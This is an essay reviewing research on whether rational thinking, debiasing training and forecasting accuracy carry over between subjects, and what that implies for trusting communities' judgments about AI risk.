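Researchers who used a wider range of problems have mostly found less evidence of a single general trait. Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov (2015), in *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, tested 243 undergraduates for seven biases, including hindsight bias, overconfidence and the sunk cost effect. They found two factors, doubted that even those were robust, and concluded that a one-factor model of rational behaviour was not plausible. Most of the reliable variation in each bias was not shared with the other biases.

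Results from the A-DMC give more support to a general trait. Parker and colleagues found that one factor fitted its six tasks well. But *Validation of Adult Decision-Making Competence in Chinese college students* (Liang and Zou, 2018) confirmed a two-factor structure among 364 students. *Individual differences in decision-making* (Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle, 2022) added four tests of biases to the original six tasks. The six A-DMC tasks could still reasonably be combined into a single score, but two factors best explained the results of all ten. One reflected gaps in people's mindware, and the other "contaminated" mindware, meaning harmful beliefs and rules such as superstitions.

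*Rational thinking as a general cognitive ability* (Grimm and Richter, 2024) found a general factor among 299 people, along with smaller factors for particular tests. Among the 191 students, rational thinking predicted academic success even after allowing for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This is good evidence that something general exists. But all four tests involved resisting a tempting wrong answer, as in the puzzle about Anne. Someone may be good at that and still know little about base rates or be overconfident.

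The number of factors a study finds can depend on which biases it tests. Berthet and de Gardelle (2023), in *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, found 108 studies that had measured individual differences in 41 biases. A researcher who picks four similar biases is likely to find one factor, while picking ten varied ones may reveal two or more. Ceschi et al. (2019), in *Dimensions of Decision Making*, complained that earlier answers disagreed and seemed to be based more on theory than on evidence.

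Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on the Rationality Quotient* (2017), a reader's summary of the book that introduced the CART, reports that scores on the test's two subtests about probability and science correlated at 0.79 with scores on all the rest combined. This strong correlation suggests that people who reason well about statistics tend to do better across the whole test. But Stanovich and his colleagues saw no reason to expect a general factor like *g*, because rational thinking depends on too many separate skills and pieces of knowledge. For example, teaching someone Bayes's rule shouldn't make them more patient about money.

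Even single subtests may mix several skills. *Psychometric properties of the short-form CART* (Tillema, Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2021) tested a Dutch translation on 185 engineering students. Only two of the 12 subtests had questions that all measured the same thing, and in seven the researchers couldn't find even a subset of questions that did. The students may not have tried very hard, though. They found the questions repetitive, and on average a fifth of the students skipped each question.

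### Noisy tests

Defenders of a general trait can reply that the tests are too unreliable to reveal it. Chance errors make two tests correlate less strongly than the skills they measure. Spearman worked out the size of this effect:

correlation between skills = correlation between scores / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

Correcting for measurement error changes some of the results a lot. In the study by Burgoyne and colleagues, the conjunction and base-rate tests had reliabilities of 0.69 and 0.46, and the correction raises the correlation between them from 0.49 to about 0.87. They may measure almost the same skill, but both are about probability. The card test's correlations with them rise only to 0.43 and 0.34. The card test was also so hard that people solved fewer than one of its ten problems on average, which left little variation for any factor to explain.

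The A-DMC's tasks also remain weakly correlated after correcting for measurement noise. Parker and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.15 between the tasks at age 30. The tasks' average reliability was about 0.66, so the correlation between the underlying skills is roughly 0.15 / 0.66 = 0.23. If every pair of the six skills had that correlation, the best single dimension would account for about 36% of the variation in them, compared with 17% if the skills were unrelated.

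By the earlier formula for estimating skill in a new subject, someone who scores 2 standard deviations above average on one task with a reliability of 0.64 has only about a 60% chance of being more skilled at another task than a random member of the comparison group. The tasks are all short pencil-and-paper problems about judgment, and they resemble one another much more than questions about elections resemble questions about deceptive alignment.

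A track record that covers more subjects better predicts performance on a new one. If seven tasks all correlate with each other at 0.15, a person's average score on six of them correlates with their score on the seventh at 0.28. By the same reasoning, a community that has done well on epidemics, elections, trivia and investments deserves more trust on a new subject than one that has answered six times as many questions about elections alone.

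### How much of it is intelligence?

These tests overlap partly because they all draw on ordinary intelligence. The CART correlates with cognitive ability at 0.69 in its full form and 0.50 in its short form, according to Scattered Thoughts. UBC Sauder reports that the A-DMC correlates at 0.61 with Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test that uses abstract patterns.

Burgoyne and colleagues estimated that their rationality factor correlated with general intelligence at 0.54 after removing measurement error, so the two shared 29% of their variation. After they controlled for intelligence, the three rationality tests still shared a common factor, with loadings of 0.73, 0.48 and 0.27. This factor might be a general disposition to think before answering, knowledge of probability, or just familiarity with questions of this type.

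Other researchers found less support for a separate trait. In *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, Erceg, Galić and Bubić found some evidence for a weak rationality factor, but most of it was explained by numeracy (skill with numbers and probabilities) and actively open-minded thinking (willingness to look for evidence against one's own view). The psychologist Timothy Bates tested twins, compared several models of how rationality is related to intelligence, and reached the conclusion stated in his title, *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*. As Dolan (2025) explains in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, the results suggest that irrationality may simply be another way of scoring low on intelligence.

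These results may depend on how people take the tests. Clever people can often see what a question is testing, especially when they answer two versions of it. Researchers can prevent this by showing each version to a different group. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports that several classic biases, including framing and anchoring effects, are largely independent of intelligence when tested this way. Scattered Thoughts similarly objects that someone who can apply Bayes's rule to an obvious question on the CART won't necessarily notice when a real situation calls for it.

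If intelligence and numeracy account for most of what carries over between subjects, a group's record on unrelated questions can't do much to help the legislator decide which group to believe about AI. Machine learning researchers, LessWrong users and staff at AI companies are mostly intelligent and numerate.

### Bias towards one's own side

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in a way that favours what one already believes. It is the most important exception to the pattern of weak but positive correlations, because it seems to depend much more on the topic than on the person.

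In 2003 Toplak and Stanovich asked university students to write arguments for and against their own positions on three questions, such as whether people should be allowed to sell their organs. The students gave more arguments for their own side on every question. But how one-sided a student was on one question barely predicted how one-sided they were on another. Students with higher cognitive ability were no less biased, though those in later years of university were somewhat less so. Each score was the difference between two small counts, so noise probably made the correlation between questions look weaker than it was.

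Stanovich, West and Toplak reviewed later experiments in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) and also concluded that the size of the bias has very little to do with intelligence. In one experiment, American students read that a car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another vehicle in a crash. About 78% wanted to ban it when it was a German car on American roads, but only about 51% thought Germany should ban it when it was a Ford Explorer on German roads. Students with high scores on college admission tests showed the same bias as the others.

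Even a person's bias on a single subject may consist of several separate tendencies. Teovanović and Berthet (2024), in *On a generality of confirmation bias*, found that people's tendencies to favour their own view when searching for information, weighing evidence and remembering it were relatively independent.

Bias is also hard to tell from a reasonable opinion. The CART measures myside bias by checking how closely people's ratings of arguments follow their prior beliefs. Scattered Thoughts objects that people may hold those beliefs because they have already heard the arguments and found them good. Someone who has studied AI risk for ten years will naturally rate the arguments that persuaded them above the ones that didn't. The car experiment avoids this problem fairly well because the evidence about the two cars was identical.

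### Does skill with numbers make it worse?

Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed that clever people may be even more biased, because they are better at finding reasons to believe what they want. For *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), they asked 1,111 American adults to interpret the results of an imaginary study. Some saw these figures about a skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
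|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

The rash got better in only 75% of the patients who used the cream, compared with 84% of those who didn't. Because 223 is by far the largest number, it is easy to conclude wrongly that the cream works. As expected, numerate people were more likely to get this right.

Other participants saw the same numbers presented as a study of whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime, and their answers depended on their politics. The most numerate people were about 45 percentage points more likely to read the figures correctly when the figures supported their side than when they contradicted it. Among less numerate people, the gap was about 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people did the harder calculation mainly when the easy answer was unwelcome.

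Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the difference between the two gaps. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a large replication with an analysis plan fixed in advance. People still tended to interpret figures in line with their politics, but the researchers found no good evidence that this tendency grew steadily with numeracy. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans.

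The claim that skill with numbers makes bias worse is therefore doubtful. But the replications don't show that this skill reduces bias, and the argument from an outside record depends on that. A group of excellent statisticians could accurately forecast elections in countries they don't care about and still misread evidence about the question that brought them together. For an AI safety charity, that question is whether advanced AI is dangerous, and for an AI company, it may be whether its own safety methods work. A professor who has spent years publicly dismissing the danger has a similar stake.

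This makes some items in a community's record more relevant than others. Most effective altruists had no reason to want a particular answer about how fast Covid-19 would spread, but many had reason to want FTX to be sound, because it was paying for their work. Their failure to question FTX seems closer to the situation they face on AI. Yet if bias on one question barely predicts bias on another, as Toplak and Stanovich found, we can learn only a little even from that failure about how they weigh evidence on alignment.

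### Open-mindedness as a general virtue

The best candidate for a general trait may be actively open-minded thinking, which is a habit rather than an ability. Psychologists measure it with a questionnaire about whether people consider other viewpoints and change their minds when the evidence changes. If some people do this on every subject, they should be less biased about AI too.

The questionnaire predicts performance on reasoning tests surprisingly well. According to Scattered Thoughts, it was a better predictor of total CART scores than the SAT, an American college admission test. But the effect isn't always large. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a study in which thinking dispositions explained only 3% of the variation in rationality beyond what SAT scores explained. They also cite 1997 work by Stanovich and West, which found that open-minded students were better at judging the quality of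 arguments about real-life issues, even after allowing for cognitive ability. This is close to the skill we want in people who assess arguments about AI.

The evidence is less encouraging for myside bias itself. In *Natural myside bias is independent of cognitive ability* (2007), Stanovich and West asked more than 1,400 students to judge factual claims related to their own lives, on topics such as smoking and religion. Smokers and non-smokers, for instance, tended to disagree about the smoking claims. The differences between such groups were almost as large among open-minded students as among the rest.

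People also describe their own open-mindedness in the questionnaire, and members of a community that admires changing one's mind know which answers sound good. A check for this in the CART research found no strong correlation between self-reported open-mindedness and concern about other people's opinions, but the scale measuring that concern relies on self-description too. An outsider would learn more by finding out whether members have changed their minds about AI when the evidence went against them, especially if they lost money or friends by doing so.

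## Does training against bias carry over to new subjects?

Different reasoning skills are only loosely related, but training might improve many of them at once. Many rationalists read about biases, practise estimating probabilities and sometimes pay for workshops because they expect this to help them think better about everything, including AI. If they are right, the third premise could still be true of them.

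To show that training against bias carries over to new subjects, researchers have to train people on one kind of problem and then test them on a different kind, preferably weeks later and without any hint that the training is relevant. Very few have done all of this.

### Lessons in statistics

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett ran some of the most encouraging experiments, reported in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (1986). They taught people the law of large numbers, which implies that a large random sample is usually a better guide to a population than a small one. Their first experiment involved 347 adults and high school students from New Jersey. Some read a four-page explanation and watched an experimenter draw coloured gumballs from an urn. Others studied three worked examples, and a third group did both, which took about 25 minutes.

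Everyone then answered questions about everyday situations in their own words. In one, a traveller called Keith plays two slot machines for a few minutes each and concludes that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which pays better. People answered well if they pointed out that Keith had seen far fewer games than the old man.

| Training | Answers that used statistical ideas | Share of those answers that used them well |
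|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| Brief definition of the law | 44% | 58% |
| Explanation with gumballs | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Explanation and examples | 64% | 71% |

The worked examples were all about things that can be measured objectively, but they helped just as much with questions about lotteries or about which college a student would enjoy. In a second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, Fong and colleagues gave different groups examples from different subjects. Again, people did no better on the subject their examples came from than on the others.

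But these people took the test right after the training, and their instructions said that the law might help with many of the problems. Fong and Nisbett later repeated the experiment with a two-week delay between training and test. People did as well as before on the subject they had trained on and worse on a new one, though still better than people with no training.

Fong and colleagues also tested students who didn't know that statistics was relevant. They telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan, half in the first week and half in the last. The interviewer said she was surveying opinions about sport, and asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A good statistical answer is that the award goes to someone who has just had an exceptional year, and his next year will probably be closer to his normal standard.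 At the start of the course, 16% of the students gave a statistical explanation, compared with 37% at the end. On a similar question about batting averages, the share rose from 50% to 70%.

The course made no difference on two other questions. In one, students had to say whether the better of two squash players should prefer a long or a short tie-break. In the other, they had to criticize a large study of marriage and athletic performance. Fong and colleagues had no explanation for this. Their students had learned a general principle and could use it outside the classroom, but only on some of the problems where statistics would have helped.

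### What different fields teach

Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, asked whether years of study have wider effects. They compared first-year and third-year graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at Michigan, and retested many of the first-years two years later. In one question, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by pointing out that crime has fallen 12% since the chief took office. The best evidence against the mayor's argument is that crime fell 18% in the two most similar cities nearby.

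On questions about statistics and research methods, third-year psychology students scored about 1.3 standard deviations higher than first-years. The difference for medical students was about 0.5 standard deviations, and law and chemistry students showed no significant improvement. The retest gave the same pattern. Psychology, medical and law students all improved at problems about conditional rules, but chemistry students didn't. In one such problem, an airport official must decide which passengers' forms to turn over to check that everyone entering the country has had a cholera vaccination.

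A smaller study at the University of California, Los Angeles, found an even sharper contrast. Psychology students in social fields averaged 41% on statistics and methods in the first year and 64% in the third. Those in fields closer to biology went from 47% to 36%, and chemistry students went from 29% to 34%, but neither change was statistically significant.

Students chose their own fields, and only 18 of the 31 chemistry students were still enrolled for the retest. But verbal reasoning improved slightly in all four fields, so the psychology students probably weren't just maturing faster. Lehman and colleagues think the differences come from what each field practises. Psychologists and doctors constantly draw conclusions from variable cases with several possible causes, whereas chemistry students in their early years mostly study causes that reliably produce their effects.

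The chemists did not improve, which suggests that demanding intellectual work does not improve reasoning in general. A community that practises thinking about samples and comparison groups will probably get better at questions that depend on them, such as whether a safety method that worked in 12 trials is likely to work in the next thousand. These studies give no reason to expect this practice to help it predict the goals of a system nobody has built.

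### A detective game and a racing team

More recently, researchers have tried to reduce particular biases with computer games. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested one called *Missing*, in which the player is an amateur detective looking for a neighbour. Players face decisions that tend to bring out these biases. After each level, experts explain the biases, and players see how biased their decisions were and try practice problems.

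The game covers three biases. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that supports an idea over evidence that could refute it. People with a bias blind spot think they are less biased than others. Correspondence bias means explaining people's behaviour by their character while overlooking their circumstances.

Participants either played the game or watched a video about the same three biases. Both reduced all three, but the game worked better, and the improvement was still there eight weeks later. In a second experiment, a different game and video reduced other biases for at least twelve weeks, although the questionnaire for one of them was too inconsistent to trust. *Debiasing Decisions* describes the effects of a single session as medium to large.

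These participants took tests designed to measure the biases they had just learned about. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) studied whether the game would help when nobody mentioned bias. They offered it to graduate business students at HEC Paris, who also had to solve a business case in one of their ordinary courses. The students were not told about the case in advance and had no reason to connect it with the game. Some happened to play before the case, and others were due to play afterwards.

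In the case, each student runs a car-racing team and must decide whether to race on a cold day despite a history of engine failures. Racing looks attractive, and a graph of past failures at different temperatures seems inconclusive. But a second graph shows the races without failures, and comparing the two makes it clear that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold, so the team should withdraw. The case is modeled on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986.

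In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 59% of the 182 trained students chose to race, compared with 72% of the 108 untrained students. Trained students were therefore 19% less likely to make the wrong choice. The article originally reported 29%, which doesn't match its own figures, but the current abstract has the right number. If the training game caused the whole difference, it prevented about one bad decision for every seven or eight students who played.

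Students chose when to play, so this wasn't a randomised experiment, and Sellier and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance. Trained students also scored slightly higher on a test of thinking before answering, but the effect remained after adjusting for those scores and for grades. The gap was larger, at 50% compared with 86%, among the 50 students who played within a day of the case, but that estimate is rough because the group was so small.

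It is less clear how long the effect lasted. Of the 57 students who had played at least six weeks before the case, 63% chose to race. That is better than 72%, but with so few students, the difference could easily be due to chance.

In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, but not significantly more against it. They also paid no more attention to temperature, which was the key to the right answer. They may have become suspicious of the tempting option without understanding the problem any better.

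Sellier and colleagues considered whether the game had simply made people cautious. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but this didn't explain why fewer of them raced. However, withdrawing was both the cautious choice and the correct one, so a second case in which caution was a mistake would have better tested whether the students' judgment had improved. This matters for AI because people who disagree about how dangerous it is often disagree about how much caution is justified.

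### How rarely anyone tests far transfer

Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, looked for every study that had tested whether the effects of training against bias last at least two weeks or change real behaviour in a very different setting. Only 12 of the 52 articles they screened qualified. All 12 tested whether the effects lasted, and most of those on games found that they did. Only one, the study of the racing case, tested whether the effects carried over to a very different setting.

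Korteling and colleagues concluded that there isn't enough evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life. They dismissed the racing result partly because they misread it as showing transfer in only 19% of the students. The 19% is how much less likely trained students were to choose wrongly than untrained students. About 28% would have withdrawn without playing the game, so it couldn't have improved their choices.

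They also made the better objection that the game mainly teaches people to look for evidence against a hypothesis when they have to test one. Students could learn this technique without losing the broader habit of defending what they already believe. That habit, the myside bias discussed earlier, is probably a bigger danger for people who have built careers on a view of AI.

In their review, Korteling and colleagues left out studies that tested people on new but similar problems, and studies that aimed to improve reasoning without describing the target as a cognitive bias. Their count therefore omits research on statistics lessons and so understates the evidence for transfer. However, they also suspect that some researchers tested for transfer, found none and never published the result.

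Another of the 12 studies suggests that some biases are harder to reduce by training than others. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (Aczel and colleagues, 2015) compared 100 Hungarian university students who had three hours of training with 54 who had none. One group learned about errors such as ignoring base rates, and another about overconfidence and three other biases. According to Korteling and colleagues, the only improvement four weeks later was in a combined score for four statistical errors, among students who had practised spotting the same error in different situations. The training produced no lasting improvement in overconfidence, one of the main biases rationalists hope to reduce.

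Newer evidence suggests that training can last and carry over to a somewhat different task. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* describes training meant to stop high school students from seeing causes where there are none. Six months later, the training still helped on a task with a different set-up and subject. But students again had to judge whether one thing caused another, so this is closer to near transfer than to transfer from epidemics to AI.

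### What an average gain looks like

The largest summary of this research in schools and universities is by Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*. They found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Their main estimate, which combines 160 results from 41 studies, is that training reduces bias by g = 0.26. Hedges' g is a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

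g = (trained group's average − untrained group's average) / standard deviation within the groups,

with a small correction for sample size. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.26 means that the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained students. Without the training, the same student would have done better than 50%. If we picked one trained and one untrained student at random, the trained one would do better about 57% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.39, which would put the average trained student ahead of between 56% and 65% of untrained students.

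Even this modest gain may be an overestimate. Swaryandini and colleagues judged that every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods. They also found some risk of publication bias, which arises when researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results.

The estimate also mostly covers the tasks that the training targeted. Swaryandini and colleagues say it is still unclear how well the learning transfers beyond the classroom. If a quarter of the gain carried over to a distant subject, the average trained person would do better there than about 53% of untrained people. An outsider choosing between two communities could reasonably ignore a difference that small.

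Longer and more varied training may do much better than average. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop, 2026) reports on semester-long classes in which students first learned a rule and committed themselves to it, then spent the rest of the semester applying it where they were likely to overlook it. Compared with students in other philosophy classes, they were less prone to every bias the classes covered except the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely. The effects were larger than 0.8 standard deviations, which would put the average trained student ahead of about 79% of the others, and lasted up to 16 months. In a University of Queensland statement (2025) about the meta-analysis, the researchers likewise said that training on a range of biases helped most.

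According to EducationHQ, the educational psychologist John Sweller has argued that there is no evidence that any teaching method can produce critical thinking, and that people think critically about a subject because they know a lot about it. Michael Noetel, who worked on the meta-analysis, says students can learn to make sound decisions, but only if they learn how decisions go wrong.

The trials are evidence against the strongest version of Sweller's view, because students improved without becoming experts in the problems' subjects. But he would expect the lack of good evidence for far transfer. If he is mostly right, someone who wants to judge claims about AI would do better to spend a year studying machine learning than a year training against bias.

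### National risk analysts

Experience might work where short courses fail. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested more than half of the people who had contributed to a European country's official assessment of risks such as floods, pandemics and war. They compared 56 of these analysts with 116 master's students in risk-related subjects. Some questions were about national risks and others were unrelated. In one type of question, people chose how to test what had caused an outcome, such as which change to a recipe had made a cake turn out well.

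Analysts showed less confirmation bias than students on both risk questions and other questions, by about the same amount. The researchers had predicted an advantage only on the risk questions. The result is some of the most direct evidence that a group that reasons well in its own subject can also reason well elsewhere.

Heerma van Voss and colleagues attribute this to experience and expertise, but the comparison can't establish that. The government had selected the analysts, and people who reason well may be more likely to become analysts. The analysts were also about 20 years older than the students on average and had 19 years of work experience, compared with the students' one. The difference in results remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience and knowledge of biases. But the groups overlapped so little in age and experience that these adjustments can't do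 much to separate the effects of the job from those of other differences between the groups.

Analysts as a group had an advantage on both general and risk questions, but a person's confirmation bias on one kind of question did little to predict their bias on the other. The correlation was only 0.19. Noise in the tests probably lowered this figure, but it is consistent with the weak links between reasoning tasks that other researchers have found.

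The study also trained both groups with a 15-minute lecture on biases and a joint discussion of the racing case, then gave them a second test. Analysts and students both showed less confirmation bias, by similar amounts and on both kinds of question. But there was no untrained group, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from just taking the test twice. Korteling and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who had watched an unrelated video became less biased over the following eight weeks, apparently through practice with the tests. The analysts and students took their second test straight after the training, so it's also unclear whether their improvement lasted.

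Analysts were no better than students at recognising their own bias. Both groups tended to think they were less biased than the average person, and the strength of this belief was unrelated to how biased they were. An outsider should therefore give little weight to a community's belief that it has overcome its biases. The researchers also did not check whether the less biased analysts made more accurate forecasts, which is what an outsider most needs to know.

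Carey Morewedge and Irene Scopelliti co-wrote this study and the studies of the game and the racing case, and Haewon Yoon co-wrote two of the three. Much of the best evidence for this kind of training therefore comes from one network of researchers. A replication by researchers outside it would be especially useful.

### The Center for Applied Rationality's workshops

The Center for Applied Rationality has tried harder than any other organisation to turn the rationalist community's ideas into a course. Its workshops last several days and cover techniques for planning, changing habits and noticing mistakes in one's own thinking. They might have larger effects than an hour and a half with a computer game because they are more intensive.

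In 2015 the Center published a study of people who had attended its workshops. They filled in a survey before their workshop and another about a year later, and on average they reported modest improvements in areas such as well-being and how they approached their work. This comparison had no control group. People often sign up for a self-improvement course when they are unhappy with how things are going, and many of them would have felt better a year later anyway. This effect, called regression to the mean, also makes the Rookie of the Year look worse in his second season.

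A control group would have fixed only part of the problem, because the survey didn't test whether participants had become more accurate about subjects the workshop hadn't covered. It relied on their own reports, mainly about their lives, personalities and habits, and someone can become happier and better organised without getting better at judging evidence about AI.

Workshop attendees were less overconfident in the LessWrong trivia survey, which is the closest thing to evidence about accuracy, but this may only reflect who chose to attend. The Center could test its workshops properly by admitting applicants at random and asking everyone who applied to forecast events in several unfamiliar subjects over the following year. Organisers of forecasting tournaments have already run similar tests with much shorter training.

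## Does forecasting skill hold across topics?

Forecasting tournaments provide the strongest evidence that good judgment carries over to new subjects, because they score the same people on questions about elections, epidemics, wars and debt. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), an American government agency, ran the best-known tournament from 2011 to 2015, in which five research teams competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It had recruited thousands of volunteers online.

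IARPA chose the questions, which included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by April 2012, whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greek debt by the end of November 2011, and whether bird flu would infect at least 20 people in China and kill at least five of them in 2012. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers at any time before a question closed.

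In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers and colleagues studied 743 volunteers who took part in both of the project's first two years. Their average Brier score was 0.15, compared with 0.27 for someone who gave every answer the same probability. World politics was therefore at least partly predictable a few months ahead, which some political scientists had doubted. At the end of each year, the project put the top 2%, its superforecasters, in elite teams.

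### How long an advantage lasts

Mellers and colleagues tested whether early success was luck. They identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had attempted only about 15 questions each. Over the remaining 174 questions, the top group still outperformed the bottom group by about half a standard deviation on average.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reviewed the project's results and reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2% would have done so. But after their first success, superforecasters joined teams of other excellent forecasters who shared information and criticised one another's reasoning. Even ordinary teams were 23% more accurate than individuals, so some of the superforecasters' later success was probably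 due to their teammates.

AI Impacts reports a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy in one year and the next across all forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein report lower correlations, 0.37 and 0.44, between people's leaderboard ranks in successive seasons. The leaderboard gave people the median score on any question they skipped, which may have made their scores more alike. On either measure, one year's results are a useful but far from perfect predictor of the next year's.

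Critics have questioned how much of this consistency is skill. Mellers's *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* describes a 2024 reanalysis by Hauenstein and colleagues, who pointed out that forecasters could choose which questions to answer and when. Someone could look skilled by picking easy questions or by waiting until the answer was nearly obvious. A person who forecasts an election the night before will usually beat someone who forecast it three months earlier. Mellers and colleagues had accounted for question choice by comparing people only with others who answered the same question, but this doesn't correct for timing.

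Results from a later IARPA contest, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, suggest that timing isn't the main explanation. One competing team, which included Atanasov and Himmelstein, tried to predict people's accuracy on later questions from their results on the first 80, their test scores and their backgrounds. With a simple measure of past accuracy, the team explained 34% of the differences in people's later accuracy. This rose to 57% when the team adjusted for when people made their forecasts and how informative each question was. If the early leaders had done well only by waiting to forecast, the adjustment should have made their past results less useful for predicting later accuracy.

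### Past accuracy compared with intelligence

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition also helps show whether a forecasting record reflects more than intelligence, because forecasters took psychological tests before they started. In the first season, scores for intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge, together with age, sex and education, explained 14% of the variation in accuracy among 326 volunteers. In the second, a shorter set of tests explained 11% of the variation among 547 paid workers. Once 20 questions had closed, what people had done in the tournament so far predicted their later accuracy better than all the tests did. For the volunteers, this was at first mainly because those who forecast more often were later more accurate. Their past accuracy became the best single predictor only after about 40 questions.

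Intelligence also seemed to matter less as people gained experience. In the Good Judgment Project, scores on Raven's matrices, the abstract pattern test, correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and at 0.10 on the last 50. A forecasting record therefore contains information that an intelligence test doesn't.

Some of that information is about effort. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that people who revised their forecasts often, and by small amounts, were more accurate, and that those who spent longer on each question also tended to do better. One superforecaster told AI Impacts that he spent perhaps fifteen minutes a day predicting and several hours reading news and listening to podcasts. A forecaster who gained an advantage by reading about Syria for hours won't have it on AI questions without also reading about AI for hours. Many people who write about alignment do read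 that much about AI, but so do many people who disagree with them.

### Training forecasters

The Good Judgment Project also tested whether training made people more accurate forecasters. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to training that took less than an hour. It taught them to look for comparison classes (sets of similar past cases) and to average several estimates, and it warned them about wishful thinking and other common errors.

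According to AI Impacts, trained forecasters' Brier scores were consistently 6% to 11% lower than those of untrained forecasters. For someone with a score of 0.15, that is an improvement of 0.01 to 0.02. Over the first two years, training correlated with accuracy at 0.17. If half the forecasters were trained, the average trained forecaster did better than about 63% of the untrained ones. The effect is slightly larger than the average for debiasing training in schools and universities, and more impressive because accuracy was measured on real events, often months later.

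The transfer is still fairly near, since the researchers designed the training for this kind of question. Trained people also updated their forecasts more often, so Hauenstein and colleagues' objection about timing applies too. However, AI Impacts concluded that training also had a direct effect.

The project asked trained forecasters which of the training principles they had used in each explanation. Only the use of comparison classes was associated with greater accuracy. Comparison classes may be a powerful tool, but AI Impacts suggests that questions with a good comparison class may instead be easier. If so, the most useful part of the training might be of little help in forecasting an unprecedented event.

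### From one topic to another

Consistent accuracy on a mixture of questions doesn't prove that a general skill exists. In a tournament on ten topics, people's skill on each topic could be unrelated to their skill on the others. If we split hundreds of its questions at random, each half will contain all ten topics, so someone who is strong on six topics will outscore someone who is strong on one in both halves. The two sets of scores will agree closely even though skill at forecasting elections doesn't predict skill at forecasting epidemics. To test whether skill carries over, we need to put the election questions in one half and the epidemic questions in the other.

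In the Good Judgment Project, Mellers and colleagues sorted questions by region, such as Latin America and China, and scored people on each region separately. People who were accurate about one region tended to be accurate about others, and a single factor accounted for a large proportion of the differences between people. The same was true when the researchers sorted questions by how long each stayed open. This is evidence for a general skill, but regions differ less than subjects do. Someone who knows how slowly the United Nations acts, or how rarely leaders resign, can use that knowledge on questions about almost any region.

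Tetlock's earlier study of political experts (1987 to 2003) allows a slightly more demanding comparison, because it measured accuracy both inside and outside each expert's speciality. The two correlated at 0.3 to 0.4. Atanasov and Himmelstein also report that experts' results on short-term and long-term questions correlated, at 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. These correlations are far from zero, but all the questions were about politics and economics.

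Forecasters in different fields may succeed by similar methods. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compares the written explanations of volunteers on a public forecasting site with those of financial analysts who predict company earnings. In both groups, more accurate forecasts came with more references to past events. The better volunteers also expressed more uncertainty than the others, but among the analysts, uncertain language was associated with larger errors. The comparison suggests that looking at the past helps in both fields, but because the two groups were made up of different people, it doesn't show whether a good forecaster of wars would also be good at forecasting earnings.

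### A one-hour test

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour assessment that combines reasoning problems with some real forecasting questions. Scores on it explain 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy about a wide variety of events. That figure is easy to misread as settling whether forecasting ability is general.

The variance in question is how much forecasters differ in accuracy, not how much of the future anyone can predict. An explained variance of 75% corresponds to a correlation of 0.87 between test scores and accuracy, which is remarkably high given that luck affects accuracy in any tournament. If the reliability of people's accuracy scores were 0.74, as in the Good Judgment Project sample described earlier, even a perfect measure of skill could explain only 74% of the variance in them. The 75% figure therefore makes most sense if it refers to people's underlying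 accuracy with much of the luck removed, or to scores that are more reliable than the Good Judgment Project's.

The figure also describes accuracy over a mixture of events, so, like the random halves of a tournament, it doesn't show how well accuracy on one topic predicts accuracy on another. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot study from the same project, in which 170 people answered 15 questions about economics, politics and popular entertainment. The topics varied, but the task was always to predict a future value from a series of past measurements.

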